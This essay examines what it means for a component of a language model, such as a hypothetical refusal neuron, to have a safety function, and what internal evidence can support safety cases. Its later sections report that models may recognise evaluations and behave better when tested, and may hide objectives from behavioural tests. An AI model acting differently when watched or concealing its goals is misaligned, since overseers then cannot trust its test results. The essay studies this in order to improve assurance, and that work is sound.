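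A refusal can have a function without achieving it every time, just as a mating display has a function even when it attracts no mate, so the 450 refusals that withheld nothing usable don't count against K. It would also be unreasonable to require training to respond directly to poisonings, because the people who write the policies and score the replies know a good deal about what is dangerous. When a company learns that its model has helped someone do harm, it may change the training examples or choose a different version of the model. Real harm then affects which components survive, although slowly and through people's decisions.

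This case most strongly supports treating refusal as a design function of the whole model, which K helps carry out. It doesn't follow that K detects danger, or that K would still contribute to safety if the developers found a better means than refusal.

Whether refusing prevents harm also depends on the request. Withholding a recipe for a poison can by itself prevent a poisoning, but refusing to help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach does not make the child safer. When K causes a refusal like the one to the parent, it may be doing what training strengthened it to do, even though the refusal defeats the developers' purpose in training the model to refuse.

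## The same function carried by different components

A model without anything like K could refuse the same requests, and the model that contains K may have other components that can perform K's function. Philosophers call this *multiple realizability*, meaning that different parts or arrangements can carry out, or "realize", the same function.

Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. He argued against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. People, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their brains differ greatly. If they do, pain can't be identical to any one kind of brain state. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. A law of economics about payments, for example, has to cover coins, cheques and electronic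 transfers, which have little physically in common. Stated in physical terms, the law would need a long list of alternatives that no physicist would treat as a single kind.

### Which differences count

The idea that different components can carry the same function would be trivial if every physical difference counted, because any two objects differ physically in some way. In Lawrence Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design remove corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. A device that pumps air under the cork to push it out is a better candidate for a different way of carrying out the function.

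The philosophers Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, set four conditions for saying that A and B realize one kind of thing differently:

- one science or model classes A and B as the same kind,
- another classes them as different kinds,
- the features that separate them in the second are among those that put them together in the first, and
- the difference is more than the ordinary variation among things of that kind.

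The third condition, the most demanding, is that A and B must be "differently the same", meaning that their differences help explain how each performs the shared function. The wings of two crows that differ only in their number of feathers fail the last condition. The conditions are also hard to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that the camera-like eyes of people and the compound eyes of insects were a genuine case, but accepted them in their 2016 book.

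The function has to be the same too. In one experiment, researchers redirected the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw much less well than ordinary ferrets, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. The function was therefore less similar than it first seemed, and the brain structures carrying it out were less different.

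By these standards, two models don't realize refusal differently just because neuron 512 does in one what neuron 9,041 does in the other. Training from different random starting weights will shuffle neurons this way. The case for different realizations would be stronger if one model refused because it matched a request against dangerous topics and the other because it worked out what would happen if it answered.

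### Different components in different models

Comparing two companies' finished models can't easily show why their refusals depend on different components, since the models differ in almost everything. Son and colleagues warn that the differences in components may reflect the models' training histories. They saw the effect of training order when they taught models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions the models didn't know the answers to. Teaching safety first produced many safety refusals but badly damaged general ability, whereas teaching it second left that ability intact.

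*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) controlled the training history more closely. The study trained each of three base models in three ways. In plain supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies. In the second method, the examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful. In the third, called ORPO, the model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The first two methods used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 concerned safety. ORPO also needs rejected replies, so its data matched only partly.

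They then used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much individual components affected refusal. In the table, components with positive scores promote refusal, and those with negative scores work against it.

| Base model | Plain imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preferences (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head has the largest effect (−0.33) | One late MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
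| Gemma 2 9B | All tested components promote refusal to a similar degree | Late MLPs pull in opposite directions (−0.44 and +0.25), and heads do little | All tested components promote refusal to a similar degree |
| Qwen3 8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | One late MLP works strongly against refusal (−0.36) | Late MLPs promote refusal (up to +0.48), and heads matter less |

A researcher looking for "the refusal head" in Llama would find a dominant head after one kind of training and a dominant MLP after another. Under plain imitation, the head with the largest effect doesn't promote refusal. In the Gemma models trained with plain imitation and ORPO, it is unclear which component matters most. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the component rankings in these two models changed a good deal (correlations of 0.45 and 0.39), while the ranking in the model trained with reasoning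 hardly changed (0.93). Such unstable rankings would be expected if many components contribute about equally, since small changes in the data would then reorder them.

Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In a separate study of fine-tuning, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), changing only the seed shifted the share of harmful requests the models answered by up to 26 percentage points, although the median difference was 5. But chance is a poor explanation of the broader pattern, because training with reasoning gave a distinctive result in all three base models.

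It is less clear that these models perform the *same* function. Gemma refused 36% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests after plain imitation, and 0.8% after training with reasoning. The models also differed in how many harmful requests they answered. Some of the differences between their components may therefore explain why they behave differently, rather than being different ways of doing the same thing. Shapiro thinks this is a general problem. If two mechanisms differ in ways that matter, they will probably do somewhat different things, and if the differences don't matter, they aren't really two mechanisms. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale add that multiple realization can look common merely because people describe the function coarsely and the parts finely. The same mismatch exists here between "refuses harmful requests" and "head 25 in layer 30".

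### One component taking over from another

The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that multiple realizability "might well begin at home", within one person at a single moment. Something like this happens in language models. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found learned features in two chat models that were inactive during ordinary refusals but became active, and helped sustain refusal, once earlier features were suppressed. A search for features active during ordinary refusals would have missed them.

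Such compensation also occurs outside refusal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport a player played. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer often contributed more to the right answer than before, though this usually made up for only part of the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared what a single attention head adds directly to the score of the correct next token, on ordinary text, with how far that score falls when the head is ablated. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was erratic, and for the same head it could be almost nothing on one token and more than the original contribution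 on another.

Possibly 30% of the repair came from rescaling, without any other component substituting for the missing one. Before a model turns its final list of numbers into scores, it rescales the list to a standard size. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Without the head, the list is slightly smaller, so the model scales everything up by, say, 2%. The score is then 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, instead of 9.5, which recovers 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

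Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components have added. When there is less to cancel, they cancel less, and the score falls by less than expected. Their contribution to repair looks like a side effect of what they normally do, so a researcher who calls them backups needs evidence beyond the repair itself.

Philosophers disagree about whether adjustments like these are multiple realization. In a discussion with Polger and Shapiro, Kenneth Aizawa suggested that the best examples would be cases where evolution had to keep something constant. The reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads, for example, has to keep working as a child's head grows. Aizawa argued that rewired ferrets are a worse example because evolution never prepared them for rewiring. Polger and Shapiro replied that multiple realization was supposed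 to provide a reason to keep psychology separate from brain science, and that nobody had thought compensation like that of the eye reflex provided one. A language model whose attention heads were never missing in training is more like the ferret than the child, which may be why its repairs are so uneven.

### Two components that can each do the job

A hypothetical model has two components, J and L. (This J is not the component that responds to the names of chemicals.) A researcher gives the model 1,000 harmful requests with both components, with J alone, with L alone, and with neither.

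| Components working | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| J and L | 950 |
| J only | 950 |
| L only | 950 |
| Neither | 200 |

Together, the two components account for 750 refusals, or 75 percentage points, but she will conclude that neither matters if she suppresses only one at a time.

One way to divide the credit comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* of a component is what it adds to the result, averaged over every order in which one could switch the components on. If J comes first, it raises the refusal rate from 20% to 95%. If it comes second, L has already done so and J adds nothing:

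J's share = ½ × [(95 − 20) + (95 − 95)] = 37.5 points

L's share is the same, and the two add up to 75. This is fairer than giving each of them zero, but no experiment on J or L in this model will change the refusal rate by 37.5 points. In a different model, where either component alone keeps the rate at 57.5%, each also has a Shapley value of 37.5 points, but losing one would mean losing 375 refusals. The Shapley value is therefore the same whether a model has a complete backup or none.

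The four counts also don't show how J and L each contribute to refusal. Both might promote refusal every time, with either one being enough. Or J might produce refusal alone while L stays inactive, like the features in the study by Prakash and colleagues. To find out, the researcher has to record L's output while J is working. If L is active, it is contributing to refusals that would have happened anyway, rather like the second of two kidneys. If L is inactive, it is a backup, and whether it has a function depends on which account of function one uses.

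### Can a component be for backup?

On Cummins's account, the answer depends on which capacity we are explaining. An explanation of how the model ordinarily refuses doesn't need to mention an idle L, so L has no function relative to that capacity. But the model can also keep refusing when J fails, and explaining this requires citing L. Relative to that capacity, L functions as a backup. The model has this capacity even if J has never failed, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The capacity may also matter in ordinary use, if J doesn't activate on some requests.

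Selected-effects theory is harder to satisfy. It allows a function to be idle most of the time, as blood clotting is, because earlier animals did get cut and clotting helped them survive. For backup to be L's function in the same sense, J must sometimes have failed during training, and L must have grown or persisted because it made up for J. Some developers switch off random parts of a network during training, a technique called dropout, which would favour backups. But McGrath and colleagues found this kind of repair in a model trained without dropout, so the need to cope with missing parts can't be the general explanation for it.

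L might have arisen in several other ways. It could have begun triggering refusals early in training, before J grew strong enough to make it unnecessary. Triggering refusals would then have been L's function once, but on a theory that requires recent selection, L would now be vestigial, like the appendix. Or J may have failed to trigger refusals for some kinds of request during training, and the algorithm strengthened L on those. In that case L's function is to trigger refusals of those requests, and its ability to replace J on others is accidental. Or L may have an unrelated job. This last possibility is worth considering if the developers used weight decay, which should have shrunk a component that did nothing useful.

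On the design account, L, like K, has no function until someone finds it and puts it to use. A developer could make L a backup by design if she tested that it can replace J and made sure that later fine-tuning preserves it. Until then, "backup component" describes what L can do, but not why it is there or whether anyone may rely on it.

### Different ways of dividing the same activations

Learned features raise a different problem, because the features researchers find can change while the network stays the same. Researchers find them by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Only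 30% of the features were shared in one set of 131,000 from Llama 3 8B.

Some of the rest were still interpretable. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted quite well when the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

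Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model, and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about three-quarters of the other runs, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or hardly ever. This average is much higher than 30%, but their model and set of features were far smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that larger sets overlap less.

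Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison removed more unstable features because they are active less often. They tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words.

The unstable features pointed in different directions in each run, but they occupied much the same *subspace*, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space of activations. Similarly, two people can draw pairs of axes that point in different directions on the same tabletop, and anyone can convert positions from one pair to the other. A classifier that had learned to recognise unstable features in one run recognised them about as well in another.

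The differences lie in how researchers describe the network, so this isn't multiple realization: there is one network, and it does one thing. But the differences still affect claims about function. If a "refusal feature" appears in one run out of ten, saying it is for refusal assigns a precise function to something that another run would have divided up differently. A claim about the subspace may hold even when a claim about the feature doesn't. A researcher can check whether the feature recurs with little effort, by training a few more autoencoders before naming it.

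### Missing, surviving and shared components

A model without a counterpart of K may still refuse as reliably as a model that has one, and a model that loses K during fine-tuning may have come to rely on something else. The absence of a component is therefore a reason to test the model's refusals, but not by itself a reason to think the model no longer refuses.

It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and assume that a safety function is intact because a component is. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakened refusals in chat models whose activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who checked only that the signal for harm was intact would have missed the change. A component of the refusal mechanism itself may also remain in place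 but have less effect. In Llama, the head that worked against refusal had an effect of −0.33 after plain imitation and −0.15 after ORPO.

One component may also serve several functions, so that changing its contribution to refusal changes something else too. Nguyen and colleagues steered their models towards refusal and gave them questions from a general-knowledge test. The accuracy of the Llama model trained by plain imitation fell from 35.5% to zero, while the equivalent Gemma model's stayed between 53% and 55%. They attribute this to an overlap in Llama, especially in the MLPs, between what the model uses for safety and what it uses for recalling facts. That may be right, but the test is multiple choice, so a model that had only forgotten the facts would still guess some answers correctly. A score of zero suggests that steering stopped the model from giving usable answers, which could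 happen without such an overlap.

### What can still hold across models

This might suggest that a discovery about K is worth little outside the model that contains it. Colin Klein has made a similar complaint about the kinds studied in other sciences. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but most of what scientists learn about brittle steel doesn't apply to brittle glass. Perhaps "refusal mechanism", like "brittle", covers things that are too different for findings about one to apply to the others.

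The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn answered this sort of worry with an example. Someone in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. He will almost certainly dial 1 again, because he wants help and knows the emergency number. His nerves and muscles could carry this out in countless ways, and a description of them that left out what he knows and wants would miss what those ways have in common. General claims can hold at the level of organisation even when the parts vary.

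*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a way to test such claims for networks. Roughly, for a network to carry out a simpler procedure, each step of the procedure must correspond to some set of components. Changing those components and running the network must also give the same result as changing the corresponding step and running the procedure.

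In one example, a small network receives four numbers and carries out a three-step procedure. It checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two results agree. For the first check, the network uses two units. One computes the first number minus the second, the other computes the reverse, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The units have equal outputs only if the numbers are equal. Neither unit performs the check alone, since a zero from one of them could also mean its difference was negative. A different network might use a single unit for this step and still carry out the same procedure.

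A general claim about refusal could take the same form. For example, models might first detect danger, then select refusal, then generate the wording, even if heads do the first step in one model and MLPs do it in another. The evidence for such a shared organisation is still thin. In all nine models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the layers with the greatest effect on refusal came late in the network. But patching a late layer replaces nearly everything the model has computed by that point, so a large effect there is not surprising.

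A claim may also apply to many models only because it has little content. Shapiro calls laws that cover very different mechanisms "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. "Every model that refuses has something that makes it refuse" is true but dull in the same way. A more useful claim is one that some model could violate, such as that a chat model which has stopped refusing a kind of request can still tell that the request is harmful. Researchers have found this pattern in several models with different components, and they can look for it in another model without first finding a counterpart of K.

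## What claims about components can support in an assurance argument

A developer who has learned something about K may want others, such as a regulator or a company that builds products on the model, to rely on that finding. Safety engineers usually justify this kind of reliance with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition that requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". An argument that a model is safe in general, with no specified use or environment, would not meet this definition. Engineers start the safety case when development starts and revise it until they retire the system.

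Safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the assistant doesn't give out working recipes for poison". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. The argument explains why those facts support the claim. A developer might argue that because a model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful test requests, it will refuse about 95% of the harmful requests it receives in use. Her count could be accurate and her argument still bad if the test requests were easier to recognise as harmful than real ones.

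*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies to find out how people build safety cases for AI. It calls a safeguard *intrinsic* if it comes from the model's own trained behaviour, and *control-based* if it comes from a filter or other outside mechanism. A claim that relies on K is therefore intrinsic. Evidence from inside models is still unusual. By the review's classification, about forty studies clearly used behavioural tests as evidence, and six clearly used evidence about mechanisms.

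They also found gaps that would weaken almost any argument about K. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than another without establishing how safe the other is. Many don't state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

### Six claims about K

An *assurance claim* is a statement in a safety case that its authors ask others to rely on. The table lists six possible claims about K, starting with the easiest to support.

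| Claim | Evidence needed | Account of function | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| K responds to harmful requests | K's activations on harmful and harmless requests with similar wording | None | K responds to alarming words, or to a refusal that has already begun |
| K changes refusals on a test set | Refusals with K working and suppressed, and with similar components suppressed | None, or Cummins's if researchers also explain how K contributes | Suppressing K disrupts other components, or they make up for its loss |
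| K reduces harm in a stated use | What users do with answers, and what they do without them | Cummins's, applied to the model and its users together | The tester counts refusals instead of harm |
| Training gave K this effect because of the effect's value | Checkpoints, and a second training run without refusal examples | Selected-effects theory | K changed for another reason, such as politeness training |
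| K will go on having this effect | New tests after every change to the model, and tests on unfamiliar inputs | Selected-effects theory, or a design function that someone maintains | Later fine-tuning weakens K, or users send new kinds of request |
| The model is safe because of K | A complete safety case that covers every serious hazard | None is enough by itself | Some dangers have nothing to do with K |

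Evidence that supports one of these claims may not support the ones before it. For example, training could strengthen K because it led the network to decline requests that raters wrongly thought were dangerous, and K might then do more harm than good.

Researchers most often have evidence for the claim about a test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability for safety, proposes several scores for such evidence. *Necessity* is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate a component. K's necessity for refusing harmful requests is 1 − 0.20/0.95, or 0.79. *Sufficiency* is the share that remains when researchers replace the activations of everything except the component. K's sufficiency would probably be close to zero because a single neuron or head can't write a refusal, but that is no reason to doubt that K matters.

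*Specificity* is harder to interpret. It is the component's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. If the only control is the refusal of harmless requests, K's specificity is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.025) = 0.97

The score is high only because there are so few refusals of harmless requests. Suppressing K removes nearly equal shares of both kinds of refusal, so the score does not show that K is almost entirely dedicated to harmful requests. Suppose a researcher adds another control, declining to supply the phone number of an invented person, and finds that suppressing K lowers the rate of declining by 0.60. K's specificity then falls to 0.75/1.375, or 0.55, although K has not changed. Anyone who reads such a score in a safety case needs to see the list of controls.

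To claim that K reduces harm in a stated use, a developer also has to say what failure rate she will accept. Suppose she allows one miss in 1,000. If that were the true rate, the chance of 3,000 test requests in a row without a miss would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore needs roughly 3,000 requests without a miss before she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. K missed 50 of 1,000 test requests, far more than she allows. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which they won't if people are searching for requests that the model misses.

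Claims about training often overstate what a component was selected for. The two parts of "K reduces harm, and training selected it for doing so" need separate evidence. Refusal training ordinarily responds only to text, not to the harm that text may lead to, so even good checkpoints rarely support the second part.

A claim about the future is hard to support because K can stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that no longer has any effect raises no error, and that a monitor built on learned features can miss a danger if those features respond unreliably to unfamiliar inputs. K's activation is low both when a request is harmless and when K has missed a harmful one. Many fire alarm panels report a broken wire to a sensor, but a network has no such signal for K unless someone builds it.

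The people who depend on K may not control it either. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI products whose underlying model another company can update without notice. A customer might then be relying on evidence about a version of K that has been replaced. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI model to write its code. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as one part of a larger system, and that developers don't currently make such safety cases available.

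The last claim in the table combines two claims, that the model is safe and that it would be less safe without K. Good evidence for the second does little to support the first. Even if K works very well, the model might still leak private data, give dangerous medical advice, or damage files while carrying out a task. K might also be the only part of the network that anyone has studied. Barez and colleagues warn researchers who have examined only the highest-scoring components against concluding that a dangerous mechanism doesn't exist, and recommend stating what share of the components was examined. For K, an accurate claim might be "among the 500 attention heads we suppressed, none affected refusals as much as K". This doesn't cover neurons, or any attention head that matters only in combination with others.

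A simplification can still be acceptable. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a *felicitous falsehood*, a statement that isn't strictly true but is true enough for its purpose. "K detects harm" might be true enough for choosing which conversations a reviewer reads first, because the reviewer will notice many of K's mistakes, but it would not be true enough for deciding to dismiss the reviewers.

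### Two components that share a detector

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Lee and colleagues describe a *barrier argument*, in which several independent safeguards each protect people from a hazard. Such an argument depends heavily on the safeguards being independent.

Suppose a model has two safeguards, and each misses 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, the second also misses 5% of the requests that the first one misses. The share that gets past both is

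0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 25 get through.

Now suppose that both safeguards depend on the same detector of harm, D, which misses 4% of harmful requests. Whenever D misses a request, both safeguards miss it. Each safeguard still misses 5% in total, so it must also fail on a small share, q, of the requests that D catches:

0.04 + 0.96q = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.0104

Even if these extra failures are independent of each other, the share that gets past both safeguards is

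0.04 + 0.96q² ≈ 0.0401

or about 4.0%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 401 get through, which is 16 times as many as before. D accounts for 400 of them. Adding a third safeguard that also depended on D would stop about one more request, whereas halving D's misses would stop about 200.

A researcher who has found two components that can each trigger refusals may therefore have found only one safeguard, or a little more than one. In the earlier example of the redundant pair J and L, the model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests with J alone, with L alone, and with both working. If J and L had missed requests independently, the model would have refused about 997 with both working. Assuming that either component can trigger a refusal when the other does not, they missed the same 50 requests.

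The developer can check for this without knowing anything about D by running the model with each safeguard alone and comparing which requests get missed. Each safeguard should miss about 50 out of 1,000 harmful requests. If the safeguards are independent, they would both miss the same two or three requests, but if they share D, they would have about 40 misses in common.

Two classifiers with no parts in common can miss the same requests because they learned from the same examples, so a large overlap doesn't prove a shared detector. For the numbers in a safety case, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause. The cause matters when the developer wants to reduce the overlap, or to predict whether it will be larger for requests unlike those she tested. Installing a safeguard separately also doesn't guarantee that it is independent, since a probe that reads the model's activations may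 be reading D's output.

### Fragile assurance

A claim can also be weak because nobody outside the company can check it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is. Seth and Sankarapu both work at the company Lexsi Labs, which may be relevant when weighing their proposal for a new kind of audit.

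The main concern with behavioural tests is their use to support claims that something is absent. A model that hides an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model without one, so more tests of the same sort can't distinguish them. Behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as that a model meets a stated measure of bias.

For the harder claims, they propose that developers provide three kinds of internal evidence in addition to refusal rates:

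- A probe has to predict from the model's activations whether a request falls under the claim. It has to give a randomly chosen request of that kind a higher score than a randomly chosen other request at least 95% of the time.
- Ablating the components that the developer has identified has to lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the direction or circuit emerged during that training.

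An independent body would set these minimum thresholds. An outside verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the results, including any failures. The probe tests whether information is present, the ablation tests for causal relevance, and the comparison provides evidence about history. The proposal goes further than most reports of safety neurons, which provide only one or two of these kinds of evidence.

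Seth and Sankarapu admit that a component could pass the tests without being what keeps the model safe, and they call this the strongest objection to their proposal. For example, a probe may give the same result every time, or removing a circuit may have exactly the predicted effect. They add that a developer could train a model to have a neat internal structure that passes the tests but doesn't matter in use. They reply that no single kind of evidence is decisive, and that faking all three kinds is harder than faking one. If a trial shows that the evidence can't be made reproducible, they think governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

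Relying on matching results from three tests has the same weakness as relying on two safeguards that share a detector. If the harmful requests in every test contain alarming words and the harmless ones don't, a component that responds only to those words could pass all three. The results would match, but the conclusion about what the component detects would be wrong. Matching results are much stronger evidence if each test uses different kinds of request.

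Comparing models before and after training also has problems. If a developer mixes examples of polite replies with safety examples, a component that changed because of the polite replies, and affects refusals only as a by-product, would still have emerged during safety training. Other components form in pretraining and are then strengthened by safety training, as seems to have happened with the refusal directions in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. Such a component passes the numerical threshold, which requires only some increase, but doesn't fit the accompanying description of a component that first emerged in safety training. It could still be just as useful as a new one.

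Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They don't think full patching is feasible there yet for models of 405 billion or more. The comparison with the base model also requires that model's weights, which companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

Barez and colleagues are also cautious about how much internal evidence can establish. They give the example of researchers who carefully studied networks that had learned to carry out operations from a branch of algebra, and explained the algorithm the networks used. A second group argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third group showed that both were incomplete. The algebra task was far simpler and better defined than refusing harmful requests. Barez and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a mechanism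 is the best one available on current evidence, and that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several.

### What one developer claims from internal evidence

Developers publish *system cards* with new models, describing what they tested and found. Anthropic's 2026 cards include evidence from the models' internals, much of it about whether a model can detect that it is being tested. If it can, good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

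The wording of these claims is mostly careful. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and adds that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The first statement is about what information the model has and the second is about whether the model uses it, so a reader can accept either without the other.

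Anthropic inhibited the representations in Claude Opus 4.6 associated with awareness of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, and other evaluations changed little, according to the result quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case the evaluations make it look safer than it is. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users.

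The two explanations give the same component different functions, with opposite implications for safety. The experiment shows that the representations affect behaviour, just as the four counts show that K does, but it can't show which explanation is right. thezvi remarks that the second explanation should not be very hard to test. One could inhibit the same representations on misuse requests that the model shows no sign of treating as tests. If the model still became more cooperative, that would suggest that the representations help it recognise misuse in ordinary conversations too.

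*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a scale of 1 to 10 that Anthropic used for the Claude Mythos 5.2 card in November. An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it. A score of 1 means a state is absent from the internal readouts. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6 for awareness of being in a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

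The scale improves on a single count of how often a feature was active, because it separates the presence of a state from its influence. But cheema makes the fair objection that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A high score means that a judge found a connection in the readouts. It doesn't establish that the model would have chosen differently without the state, unless someone also intervened on that state. Even if the model would have chosen differently, a reader needs to know whether that choice would have been better or worse.

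A component's label can imply more than the experiments behind it support. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists learned features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and researchers used gradients to estimate which of them mattered causally. Such an estimate can support the claim that a feature influenced a certain output, but it doesn't show that the feature's function is to help the model avoid suspicion. The same limit applies to "safety neurons", which are named in much the same way.

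Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts its analyses of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", where they help readers decide how far to trust the behavioural tests. Current methods support this use better than the more ambitious one of proving that a model is safe. At about that time, Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of what its models did in a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than because of anything researchers had found inside them.

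### Whether assurance needs any talk of purpose

Someone deciding whether to release a model may think she doesn't need to know what K is for. If careful tests show that K reliably causes refusals in the stated use, she can put that in the safety case. The example of the two networks with identical weights seems to support this view, since it would be absurd to approve one and reject the other because of where K's weights came from. Barez and colleagues ask more broadly whether anyone would need to understand a model's mechanisms if its safety could be guaranteed in some other way.

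She is right about the first three claims in the table. Whether K responds to a request, changes a refusal or reduces harm doesn't depend on where K came from. A safety case can also drop the word "function" without harm and list K's effects, with the conditions under which researchers measured them.

But a list of effects isn't enough to identify a malfunction. Suppose that after fine-tuning, K no longer responds to questions about a common painkiller, and the model refuses 40 fewer requests in a test. These results show that K has changed, but we need to know what K is supposed to do before we can judge whether it needs repair or whether the developer should be pleased that patients can now get answers. Staff who monitor the model need the same information to decide which changes to report as failures.

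A developer can also write a specification and check K against it, instead of taking the standard from K's training. This gives K a design function. A specification is usually the better standard for assurance, because training may have selected K for something no sensible specification would require, such as declining requests that contain alarming words.

Purpose might also give us a reason to expect K to persist. We expect a healthy heart to keep pumping partly because selection shaped hearts to pump under the conditions animals ordinarily meet. A component that training selected for its effect may likewise be more dependable than one that just happens to have that effect.

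How far this is true depends on whether the weights change. While they stay fixed, K is the same in every copy of the model, whatever its history. But its history can still provide evidence about how K handles requests that the tests left out. Refusal training may have exposed K to a much wider range of examples than any later test. If K grew stronger because it helped across that range, its success on 1,000 test requests is less likely to be an accident of which requests the testers chose.

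Once the company fine-tunes the model, past selection gives much less reason to expect K to keep its effect. The ancestors of blind cave fish had good eyes because of selection, but their descendants lost them over generations in the dark. If later training contains no refusal examples, nothing in it favours keeping K's effect, and other changes may remove it. The evidence from networks is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakened refusals, but several refusal directions outlasted the training stage that produced them. A history of selection therefore justifies some expectation that K will persist, but only while something like the original selection continues.

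The developer can maintain K by including refusal examples in every round of fine-tuning, testing K afterwards, and rejecting versions in which it has become too weak. She then expects K to last mainly because of what she is doing now, and that reason would be nearly as good if K had first arisen by accident.

K's history is more useful for deciding where to look for failures. If the refusal examples were all short requests in English, the developer has a reason to test long conversations and other languages first, even if K has passed every test so far.
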